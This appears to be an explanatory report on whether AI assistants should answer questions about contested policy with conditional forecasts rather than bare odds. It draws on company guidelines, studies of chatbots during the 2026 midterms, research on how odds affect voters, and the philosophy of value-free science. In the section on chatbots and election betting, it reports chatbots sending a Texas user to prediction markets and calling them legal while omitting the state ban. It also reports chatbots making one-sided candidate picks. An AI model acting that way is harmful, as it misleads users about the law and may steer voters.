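# Conditional forecasts as a way for AI assistants to stay neutral on contested policy

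## What is proposed, and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer many questions about politics, including what a disputed law would do. Suppose a state legislature is debating a bill to raise the minimum wage from $12 to $16 an hour, and a user asks an assistant whether the bill will cause job losses. The assistant could say that there is about a 30% chance of job losses in the next two years, or that the chance is 40% if the bill passes and 25% if it fails.

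The first reply is an unconditional forecast, or bare odds. It gives a probability for an outcome without stating any assumption about what people or governments will do. The second reply contains two conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of the outcome if a stated condition holds. The condition here is the passing of the bill. A conditional pair is two forecasts of the same outcome, one if the condition holds and one if it does not. The proposal is for assistants to answer questions about contested policy with conditional pairs, because bare odds can favour one political side without anyone intending it.

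Few users ask an assistant outright how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes following the news, researching policy and finding government services. Only about 0.01% contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. This suggests that if assistants do sway anyone's politics, they mostly do it while answering questions that look like requests for information.

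### How bare odds mix two claims

All the numbers for the minimum-wage bill are invented. Let "job losses" mean that the state's restaurants and shops employ at least 1% fewer people in two years than they do today. Call that outcome Y, and call the passing of the bill A. The expression P(Y|A) then stands for the probability of Y given A. If the bill has a 30% chance of passing, the bare odds follow from the conditional pair by simple averaging:

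P(Y) = P(A) × P(Y|A) + P(not A) × P(Y|not A) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 29.5%

The "about 30%" in the first reply combines a claim about the legislature (how likely the bill is to pass) with a claim about the labour market (how job losses differ with and without it). If two wavering senators come out in favour and the chance of passing rises to 70%, the sum becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 35.5%. A user who asked last week and asks again today sees the risk of job losses rise by six points, and could easily take this for new evidence against the bill. But the bill's estimated effect on jobs hasn't changed. The six points are the 40-point rise in the chance of passing multiplied by the 15-point gap between the two branches.

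Readers also cannot recover the two conditional forecasts from their average. An economist who thinks the bill makes no difference would put the chance of job losses at 29.5% either way. Another, who expects higher pay to bring more customers into shops, might say 22.5% with the bill and 32.5% without it. Given a 30% chance of passing, both arrive at bare odds of 29.5%, the same as the forecaster who thinks the bill raises the risk from 25% to 40%. Supporters and opponents disagree about the bill's effect on jobs, and they cannot tell from the bare odds which view the assistant has adopted.

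Bare odds are still useful for some decisions. A restaurant owner deciding whether to sign a lease wants to know how the local economy will probably look, given that the bill may or may not pass, so 29.5% is the right number to use. A voter deciding whether to support the bill needs the difference between the forecast if it passes and the forecast if it doesn't.

### Baselines and causes

The 25% in the example is the baseline, the chance of job losses without the policy, against which forecasters measure the policy's effect. But "the bill fails" covers more than one future. Legislators who vote it down might leave the wage at $12 or settle on $14. Suppose those are equally likely, with a 20% chance of job losses at $12 and a 30% chance at $14, which still averages to 25%. The bill then adds 20 points of risk compared with current law, 15 compared with a failed vote, and 10 compared with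 the compromise. All three are defensible answers to "what does the bill add?", and an opponent and a supporter would pick different ones.

More seriously, readers may conclude from the 15-point gap that the bill causes the extra risk, which P(Y|A) alone does not support. The bill might have no effect on jobs, while a downturn both angers voters into demanding higher pay and leads shops to cut staff. If the chance of job losses is 50% in a downturn and 20% otherwise, and a downturn is present in two thirds of the futures in which the bill passes and one sixth of those in which it fails, the conditional forecasts are exactly 40% and 25%. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, the downturn) makes both the condition and the outcome more likely, so that they occur together without one causing the other.

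A causal forecast is a forecast of what would follow if someone chose to bring about the condition. The usual notation, P(Y|do(A)), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the downturn story, imposing the bill would leave the chance of a downturn at a little under 32%, and the causal forecast would be 29.5% with or without the bill. The same conditional forecasts, 40% and 25%, are therefore compatible with either a harmful or a harmless bill.

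Voters and legislators are choosing whether to adopt a policy, so they need P(Y|do(A)), the probability of outcome Y if policy A is put in place by intervention, rather than P(Y|A), the probability of Y given that A is observed. The difference is easy to miss in English. "If the bill passes, there is a 40% chance of job losses" can mean either, and most listeners will hear the causal claim.

### What the companies ask of their assistants

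In this report, neutrality means answering a contested question without favouring one political side, as judged by a stated test. Companies that make AI assistants have published rules on neutrality, under some political pressure. In November 2025, Anthropic described how it trains Claude for "political even-handedness", and Fortune (2025) presented the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" as context for the announcement.

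In *Claude's Constitution*, the long document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's main rules. They hope that users of every political leaning will rightly find Claude "fair and trustworthy". By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should generally not volunteer political opinions, which they compare to the reticence of most professionals who deal with the public. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually make it. It should remain accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics, and try to represent several perspectives where people lack an "empirical or moral consensus". Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can switch off the balanced treatment, for instance in an app for debate practice.

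The passage on political topics contains no rule about forecasts. The clause about missing empirical consensus comes closest, and it would apply to the example because economists disagree about minimum wages. It seems to require the range of what informed people expect, which neither reply gives, rather than one figure (or one pair of figures) that averages their expectations.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), published in February, encouraged the models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda. The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) barred the assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counted selective emphasis and refusal to engage as steering. The assistant was to stress the positions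 with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and generally to give context without taking a stance on moral ones. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published in March, added that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. It also repeated OpenAI's promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT, which are the standing instructions the company gives the model.

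The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI has reorganised its guidance around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear on forecasts in a general way. In Newsroom America's summary, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

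The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules on objectivity did not mention forecasts either, and forecasts don't fit neatly into those rules. "Will the bill cost jobs?" has the form of a factual question, but no evidence can settle it in advance. In one sample answer, to a user who asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, OpenAI approved a reply that higher taxes can pay for public services but may discourage investment or drive capital abroad. This reply is already conditional, and it resembles a pair of scenarios. A scenario (or pathway) is a consistent description of one possible future, usually given without a probability. The reply indicates likelihood only through "can", "may" and "could", so a reader can't tell whether capital flight is a remote possibility or the most likely result. The wording also treats the two sides slightly differently. It states directly that the revenue "can"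 be significant, but presents most of the specific harms as what "opponents suggest".

The 2026 revision includes a principle that may matter more for the proposal. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what a user really wants. The minimum-wage question is ambiguous because the user may be asking what will happen to jobs or how the bill would affect them. An assistant chooses the first reading without telling the user if it replies "about 30%", and the second if it gives only the conditional pair.

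The usual checks can also miss slant in bare odds. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that when bias appeared in the company's models' answers, it most often took the form of personal opinions, lopsided coverage or charged language. "There is about a 30% chance of job losses" contains no opinion about the bill and no charged words.

### The proposal, and how it could fail

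In the strongest version of the proposal, an assistant asked what a contested policy would do states the exact condition, such as a bill passing as now drafted by a given date, and the baseline for comparison. It gives the probability of the outcome under each and tells the user that these are causal forecasts. It gives the chance that the bill passes separately, to anyone who wants it. The assistant then leaves the user to decide whether, for example, better pay justifies a 15-point rise in the risk of job losses.

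For the minimum-wage bill, the user would get the conditional forecasts of 40% and 25%, and the 30% on request, instead of the bare odds of 29.5%. As long as nothing confounds the pair of forecasts, this loses no information, because the user can calculate the bare odds from the three numbers but can't work backward from the bare odds to all three.

It could go wrong in a number of ways:

- Someone has to choose the outcome. A pair of forecasts about job losses shows the bill at its worst, and a pair about the incomes of low-paid workers might show it at its best. Both could be perfectly accurate.
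- Someone also has to choose the condition. "If the bill passes" directs attention to the risks of acting, "if the legislature lets the wage stand" to the risks of not acting.
- The baseline can move the apparent effect of the bill from 10 points to 20, as above, with no change in anyone's view of the labour market.
- The assistant may offer P(Y|A) where the user needs P(Y|do(A)), or the user may take the one for the other.
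- The numbers inside the pair may themselves be slanted. If a model has absorbed one side's view of minimum wages from its training text, putting "if" in front of the forecast does not take that view out.
- A single pair may hide disagreement among experts in the same way that bare odds hide the difference between the branches.
- Only one branch ever happens. With a 30% chance of passing, there is a 70% chance that the forecast of 40% never meets a test, and an assistant whose forecasts mostly escape testing has little to show that they deserve trust.
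- Users may forget the "if". Someone who comes away remembering "a 40% chance of job losses" has a worse picture of the future than someone who heard 29.5%.
- The answer may change the politics. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, since its way of responding works more like a policy than like a single choice. If enough voters see 40% against 25% and turn against the bill, its chance of passing falls, and the overall chance of job losses falls with it. The pair has then become part of a self-affecting forecast, one whose publication changes the outcome it is about (the literature says "performative"). Bare odds can do this too.
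- Some people do want the bare odds. The restaurant owner with the lease has asked a reasonable question, and an assistant that will only answer in conditionals has withheld the number that the owner needs.

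## Chatbots and odds in the 2026 US midterms

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many people wanted bare odds. The best-known odds came from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 74 cents and pays $1 when a candidate wins, people usually read the price as a 74% chance of winning. Trading in election contracts on Kalshi, a leading platform, passed $2.5 billion over the cycle, compared with $1.3 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026).

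A candidate's chance of winning is an unconditional forecast about politics, though not about policy. Researchers have studied the effects of election odds on an audience far more closely than the effects of forecasts about laws.

### Asking a chatbot for odds

In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) of Princeton University sent the same request to the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, ten times each. The supposed user was an Austin resident who wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race and asked for the current odds and a place to bet. In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot referred the user to a prediction market, usually Kalshi or Polymarket.

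Betting on elections is a crime in Texas, though the platforms' defenders argue that federal law overrides the ban. Every chatbot mentioned the ban when the researchers asked about it in a separate conversation, but fewer than half of the 50 replies to the betting request mentioned it, and 37 presented the market as a legal place for the bet.

The user in the 48 runs had asked where to bet, so the results mostly show chatbots following the user's request. The test was about legal safeguards, and it doesn't show how the same chatbots would answer a plain "who will win?". It is more telling that Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to feed their data into products from Google, Perplexity and Grok, because the market's odds are the easiest answer to give when a live price is built in.

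An informal test supports the same conclusion. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, a post on a partisan newsletter, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots in October to consult polls and betting markets and predict who would control Congress. He allowed one answer each and banned conditional forecasts such as "it depends on turnout". All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would take both chambers. When he withheld the polls and markets, six of the ten predicted a Republican Senate. This was one exercise by one writer, but it suggests that chatbots' election forecasts mostly repeat polls and betting markets. Most disputed bills have no active market or polling average to copy, so an assistant that gives odds has to produce its own.

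### Recommendations that look like odds

Since September, the news outlet behind the website Voting Monitor has put an identical set of voters' questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) nearly every day. It built the site because no public record existed of what chatbots tell voters, according to Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026). Claude writes the site's daily findings and a GPT model checks them, so models from two of the companies under study help describe the results. The data are public.

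Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* reports that at least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate on 42% of identical questions in the 30 days to 1 November. In seven of the eight races with polls, the chatbots' picks were more one-sided than the polls by over two points. In the Ohio Senate race, the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, led by 4.6 points in the polls and 23 points in the chatbots' picks.

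These percentages describe recommendations to voters, not probabilities of winning. In a typical question, a supposed undecided voter in Alaska says that foreign policy and Arctic security matter most and that the priority is a strong military presence, then asks which candidate's record fits that priority best. A chatbot that names the Republican, Dan Sullivan, has recommended him to one kind of voter.

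The totals therefore depend on which questions the site asks. According to Voting Monitor's *Alaska U.S. Senate Race 2026*, every chatbot named Sullivan at least 94% of the time on questions about veterans and the military, and always named the Democrat, Mary Peltola, on Native subsistence. Peltola would have led the picks if the site had asked fewer questions about veterans and more about subsistence, even with no change in any chatbot's answers. The lopsided picks also don't show that the chatbots misjudged how close the races were, because the site didn't ask them about that.

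The site itself labels the chatbots' picks "Not a forecast", but it blurs the difference by also publishing a composite figure for each candidate, apparently a simple average of the picks, the market odds and the polls. Peltola's figure was 55%, which doesn't measure her chance of winning, her share of the vote or how often the chatbots recommended her.

One of the findings bears directly on conditional forecasts. The four chatbots almost always agreed on who suited a voter concerned about health care or tighter immigration enforcement, but on the cost of living they agreed only about one time in five, Alaska News reports. In Texas, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named the Democrat, James Talarico, on 222 of 230 cost-of-living questions, and Grok named the Republican, Ken Paxton, on 79 of 80. (Whether a pattern like that amounts to slant is a matter for the tests described later.)

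A likely reason is that the cost-of-living question needs a forecast. An assistant can match a voter who wants tighter enforcement to a candidate by reading the platforms. But both parties' candidates promise lower prices, so choosing between them means judging how each candidate's policies would affect prices. In Iowa, Gemini picked the Republican, Ashley Hinson, and cited tax cuts, energy policy and spending restraint to fight inflation. That reasoning rests on a conditional forecast that prices will be lower if Hinson's policies take effect than under the alternative, but Gemini gave no probability or baseline for it. ChatGPT chose the Democrat, Josh Turek, because his platform "most directly centers household affordability", which describes what Turek emphasises without examining how his policies would affect prices.

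The test probably produced more picks than ordinary conversation does, because each question came with a lettered list of candidates. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT replied to a West Virginia voter that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. Still, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported just before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates. In a Pew survey cited by Alaska News, 8% of American adults said in October that they were using chatbots for election information, and four in ten of those, or about 3% of adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

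### How the markets' odds compared with the results

The table shows the chatbots' picks alongside the market odds, the polls and the results. The Alaska and Michigan figures date from 1 November, and the Michigan figures come from Voting Monitor's *Michigan U.S. Senate Race 2026*. The Texas figures date from late September and come from Voting Monitor's *Texas U.S. Senate Race 2026*. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) gives the Alaska count, and *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) gives the Michigan count and the Texas outcome. The South Carolina price is from the afternoon of election day and comes from Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026).

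| Senate race | Chatbots' picks | Market odds | Polls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Sullivan (R) 53%, Peltola (D) 43% | Peltola 74% | Peltola 46%, Sullivan 43% | Peltola won, 50.1% to 45.8% |
| Michigan | El-Sayed (D) 50%, Rogers (R) 45% | El-Sayed 73% | El-Sayed 48%, Rogers 46% | El-Sayed won, 52.2% to 45.8% with 92% counted |
| Texas (September) | Talarico (D) 46%, Paxton (R) 39% | Talarico 59.5% | Talarico 46.7%, Paxton 45.7% | Talarico won |
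| South Carolina | not tracked | Graham (R) 70% | not tracked | Andrews (D) won |

South Carolina counted as a high-profile miss, but a candidate with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten. Kalshi and Polymarket have made this point about earlier upsets. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that the markets gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Wisconsin governor's primary in August, which she lost to David Crowley. The same defence applies there, since a candidate with those odds should lose one time in twenty.

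The defence applies to any single result, so only a long record can test a set of odds. Over that record, about 70% of the candidates priced near 70% should win. One election night adds less to the record than the number of races suggests, because a national swing moves many of them together. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found markets no better than statistical election forecasts for most of the campaign, but better near election day, when the polls were out of date. An unnamed source also told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were "about 98 percent accurate", but that figure means little without a definition of accuracy for probabilities.

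### Odds and turnout

Well-founded odds can still affect the people who read them. *Projecting Confidence*, by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020), reports the best-known experiments on this, which concern the difference between presenting a forecast as a vote share and as a chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of a two-way vote, with a standard error of two points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning, because they would lose only if the forecast were too high by more than one standard error. Both numbers describe the same forecast, but 52% sounds like a close race and 84% sounds like a rout. In Alaska, likewise, a three-point lead in the polls coincided with a market price of 74%.

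In a survey experiment, Westwood and colleagues showed some people a projected share of the vote and others a chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about who would win, and some participants confused the two percentages. The researchers then had people play an election game in which voting cost money and players earned money if their side won. Players voted less when the stated odds were lopsided, but changes in projected vote share had no clear effect.

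In survey data from the 2016 election, people who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report voting. The study found that outlets with liberal audiences covered forecasts more, and that the effect tended to be stronger for the side that was ahead. Westwood and colleagues therefore suggested that forecasts may have reduced Hillary Clinton's vote.

Later work supports the result about certainty. In *High Chances and Close Margins* (2019), Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen compared forecasts given as a chance of winning with forecasts given as a margin of victory. Forecasts given as chances led people to more extreme beliefs about who would win, even when the two forecasts were statistically equivalent. The same pattern appeared in how people interpreted public forecasts of the 2016 election.

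The effect on turnout is much less certain. A game for small sums leaves out party loyalty, civic duty and campaigns' efforts to get people to the polls. The 2016 survey data are correlational, and people who care less about politics may be both quicker to assume a decisive result and less likely to vote. Experiments also differ on the direction of the effect. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Marina Agranov and colleagues (2018) also ran laboratory elections and found that people voted more when they expected their side to be ahead. If that is the usual response, published odds help the favourite, but they help the underdog if the favourite's supporters stay at home, as Westwood and colleagues suggest.

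Field evidence is mixed too. In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber and colleagues showed polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable lead to voters in US governors' races. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the election was but did not affect whether they voted. A much larger follow-up also found little relationship between those beliefs and turnout. This evidence comes from polls, though, and odds seem to shift beliefs more than polls do.

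The largest drop in turnout comes from a case where voters were nearly certain of the result. Some French overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the national result. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used a change in the voting schedule to estimate that this knowledge cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. But a voter who knows the result is in a different position from one who has read that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning.

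Odds make elections look more settled than vote shares do, and under some conditions this keeps people from voting. The evidence doesn't establish that ordinary odds discourage one party's voters in real elections, or which party that would be.

### Inevitability and endorsement

Odds might also change what people want. Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost had people read differing accounts of George W. Bush's and Al Gore's chances of winning. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), they report that partisans found the outcome they disliked more desirable as it seemed more likely, and the one they wanted less desirable as it seemed less likely. People without a strong stake did not show this shift.

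Their second study is especially relevant here because it concerned a policy. Students read that a change in tuition fees was more or less likely, and those who faced a large change adjusted their view of it in the same way. If this carries over to legislation, an assistant that gives a bill a 90% chance of passing may make opponents a little less opposed to it, and one that gives it a 10% chance may make supporters less enthusiastic.

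Research on bandwagon effects, in which people move towards whichever side seems to be winning, mostly uses polls. Mike Farjam (2021) held online votes on real political organisations and found that options with majority support gained an additional 7% of votes when participants saw polls first. David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014), in *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, also found that people's support for policies moved towards the level of public support they had read about. The French voters who already knew the exit polls were also more likely to back the expected winner.

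However, polls and odds give people different reasons to change their views. A poll shows what other people think, and someone unsure about a minimum wage could reasonably take 65% support as a hint that the idea has merit. The 30% chance of passing in the earlier example, by contrast, might only reflect a hostile committee chair. Experiments with polls may therefore overstate how much odds on a bill would change people's views.

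Some evidence also suggests that people's opinion of a policy depends less on how likely it is than on whether it has taken effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Kristin Laurin (2018) surveyed people just before and just after changes took effect, including a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and a smoking ban in Ontario. People viewed the bans more favourably in the days after they began than in the days before, although they already knew beforehand that the bans were coming.

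Finally, users may take odds for an endorsement. A user told that there's "about a 30% chance of job losses" may conclude that the assistant opposes the bill or, if 30% sounds low, supports it. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest evidence concerns default options. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, found that people treat a policymaker's choice of default as a sign of what the policymaker recommends, even though a default is not formally advice. Users may draw the same inference from an assistant's odds, particularly when the assistant will also name a candidate on request in the same conversation, whereas newspapers usually keep forecasts and endorsements on separate pages.

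### From elections to policies

How far this applies to policy forecasts depends on what they predict. An election forecast resembles P(A), the chance that the bill passes, because both predict which side will win a political contest. The bare odds in the minimum-wage example were P(Y), the chance of job losses, which doesn't predict a political winner.

The discouragement effect applies best to referendums, where the public votes on the policy itself. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2024) studied Swiss referendums using daily records of postal votes in Geneva, and found in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* that turnout rose sharply right after the release of a poll that showed a closer contest. Most citizens can't vote on a bill in a legislature, so odds on its passing could discourage only other efforts, such as calling a senator, donating or protesting.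 It is hard to find experiments that show people the odds on a real bill and then track these efforts. The turnout studies offer almost no guidance for P(Y).

The evidence on inevitability applies more broadly, since the tuition study was about a policy and the shift didn't depend on anybody voting. But that study also concerned the chance that a change would happen, not the chance that it would have a particular consequence. A user who hears that job losses are 80% likely might become resigned to them or more determined to stop the bill. The experiments described here don't distinguish between those reactions.

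In Westwood and colleagues' account of 2016, forecasts could hurt one party because its supporters saw more of them. With an assistant, the partisan effect might differ because users could be on both sides of a bill. The odds could discourage people on either side from taking part by making them complacent or hopeless. Over many bills these effects might roughly cancel out, but they could still hurt the losing side on a particular bill.

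Odds that change what people do are self-affecting forecasts. Mathematicians and economists have used a proof to address whether such a forecast can still be right once supporters and opponents have read it.

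## Two arguments that if-then forecasts are more neutral

There are two main arguments that a conditional pair treats the sides of a debate more fairly than bare odds. The first is that it lets an adviser report what a policy would do without judging whether the policy is worth having. The second is that it can stay correct after people have read it and reacted, which bare odds sometimes can't. The first argument is older, and philosophers have debated it for over a century.

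### Means, ends and the cost of a mistake

In his 1904 essay *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, the sociologist Max Weber explained how a journal could criticise legislation and still be strictly scientific. Once someone has chosen an end, social scientists can estimate whether a given means will achieve it, what else the means will bring about, and how much the person will have to sacrifice of other things they value. They can also point out inconsistencies in the person's aims. But an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do". The person acting has to weigh the results, and Weber counted inaction as a choice too.

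On this view, an expert can supply the forecasts of 40% with the minimum-wage bill and 25% without it, but can't say whether better pay is worth the extra risk. Weber also thought that a sound proof in social science should convince someone from a distant culture who rejects the ideals at stake. By that standard, a supporter and an opponent of the bill should be able to accept both forecasts. Weber rejected compromise as a route to objectivity, since the "middle course" is scientifically no truer than the ideals of the extreme left or right. An assistant that recommended a compromise of $14 would be taking a political position just as much as one that recommended $12 or $16.

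Weber's division of labour only works if experts can establish the facts without using their values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. The usual arguments, such as that scientists choose their topics according to their values, let an opponent reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner argued that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, which is part of the science itself, requires a value judgment. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

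Suppose two economists have the same moderate evidence that the minimum-wage bill will lead to job losses, and each must say yes or no to whether it will. One says yes because she is more afraid of missing a real threat to jobs, while the other says no because he is more afraid of blocking a pay rise over a false alarm. Since they agree on all the facts, their answers differ only because of their values.

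Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. The scientist should give them both the same probability and let each decide whether to use the vaccine.

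The same reasoning applies to voters who see the conditional pair for the bill. Assume the pair is causal, so the bill raises the risk of job losses by 15 percentage points. A voter who thinks job losses would be four times as bad as the higher pay is good will weigh the added risk at 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 times the benefit and support the bill. A voter who thinks they would be ten times as bad will weigh it at 1.5 times the benefit and oppose the bill. Both voters can use the same pair of forecasts, which doesn't favour either position.

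In Jeffrey's vaccine example, one probability is enough because nothing the doctor does can change whether the batch contains virus. But a bill may change the chance of job losses, so Jeffrey's reply, applied to policy, supports giving one probability if the bill passes and another if it doesn't, rather than a single overall probability.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that 40% is the right probability, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that this objection and the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability were among the most serious difficulties for his view, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. An assistant can't easily avoid Rudner's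 point, because it has to display some number, and displaying 40% means treating it as accurate enough to show.

### Betz's defence of hedged advice

The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013) gives a more flexible answer than Jeffrey's in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He defends the ideal that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings, and he gives two political reasons for it. The first is that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts indirectly through their findings. The second is that people lose some autonomy in their private lives if the findings they rely on are shaped by someone else's moral values. Both reasons seem to apply to a few companies whose assistants answer political questions for millions of people.

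Betz takes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, more seriously than any other critic. One of her main examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume there is a dose below which dioxins are harmless. The evidence doesn't settle these choices. Overestimating the risk can shut down useful businesses, while underestimating it can expose the public to a poison. Douglas concludes that scientists have a moral duty to consider those consequences when they choose.

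Betz accepts that this follows if scientists must give a plain answer, such as "dioxins cause cancer", but he denies that they must. They can report a range, repeat the analysis with each of the competing models, or say only that an effect is possible. They can also state a result conditionally, as in "if we accept this error rate, then we find that". Betz argues that scientists no longer assert an assumption once they put it in the "if" part of a claim. They can do this even with a moral assumption, and he points out that Douglas herself recommends it.

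This defence requires more than the conditional pair provides. Saying "if the bill passes" lets the assistant avoid claiming that the bill will pass, but the 40% still depends on a view of how employers respond to higher wages, which economists dispute. To follow Betz, the assistant would have to put that view in the "if" part as well. It might say that the risk with the bill is 50% if employers respond as strongly as the most pessimistic studies suggest, and 27% if they respond as weakly as the most optimistic ones suggest. (These numbers are invented too.) A user could then see how much of the forecast depends on disputed economics.

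It might also have to give up percentages. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities, but Betz thinks the evidence is often too weak for them. He recommends the guidance that the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors in 2010, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge and reserves probabilities for the top two. Below those, authors can give a range, an order of magnitude or just the direction of a change, and at the lowest level they may only be able to say that scientists understand the process poorly. If economists can agree only on the direction of the bill's effect, then a forecast of "40%" is too precise, whether or not it is conditional.

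### Where values could come back in

Douglas doubted that hedging would be enough. Anyone who states an uncertainty must judge that the statement is accurate enough, and she regards the decision to ignore any remaining doubt as a moral one. Betz replies that advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as facts everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. These facts could in principle be false, but no sensible decision depends on that possibility. He imagines a "frank scientist" who tells politicians that nobody can give reliable odds, lists what could happen under each option and what the evidence rules out, and leaves them to decide how much risk to take.

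The reply answers Douglas's objection, but it may make the advice useless. "The bill could cost jobs, and jobs could also disappear without it" is as secure as any claim about plutonium, but voters can do little with it. It might not even be neutral in effect, because where people expect the supporters of a change to prove their case, "nobody knows" helps those who prefer current law. Betz acknowledges the worry that careful advice could lead to worse decisions or go unheard. He says the critics who raise this worry offer no detailed evidence, but that it deserves investigation.

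Rudner assumed that scientists must answer yes or no. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, generalises this to any required form of advice, such as a percentage, a step on a fixed scale or a short sentence. What an adviser knows may not fit that form. If the evidence supports anything from 30% to 50% and the audience wants one number, 30% risks false reassurance and 50% risks false alarm. Even choosing 40% requires someone to decide that it strikes the right balance between those errors.

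Steele also repairs Rudner's argument about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. People may hold a degree of belief without having chosen it, but giving the public a figure is an act with consequences that the adviser can foresee.

Betz would answer the problem of form by reporting the whole range. He accepts that advisers may lack the time or ability to identify and state every uncertainty, but he thinks the value-free ideal is still worth approaching, even if it is hard to reach. Steele thinks advisers have to make value judgements for "deep-seated pragmatic reasons", so the two differ partly over how much practical limits should matter. They matter a lot for an assistant, because most users want a short reply. But "30–50%" is barely longer than "40%", so an assistant has little excuse for giving the single number. Keeping the reply short is harder when the answer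 needs several ranges under several economic assumptions.

A further objection is that some value judgements are too deeply embedded in a forecast for anyone to state. Wendy Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, examines the philosopher Eric Winsberg's version, which applies even to forecasts that are already conditional, such as a 90% chance of two to three degrees of warming this century if emissions continue at current rates. Climate modellers have spent decades deciding which physical processes to add to their models and in what order, partly according to which predictions society cares about most. Nobody can now work out how each decision affected the 90% figure, so nobody can correct for them all or list them as conditions.

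Parker agrees that social values have some influence of this kind but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. Modellers may add a process because they already have the code for it or are experts on it. The same could be said of language models, whose developers make many choices about training text and feedback, often for reasons of cost or convenience, and can't trace how each one affects a forecast about minimum wages. But a choice made for convenience can still tilt the forecast towards one side, so even if Parker is right that values have less influence, the forecast may not be neutral.

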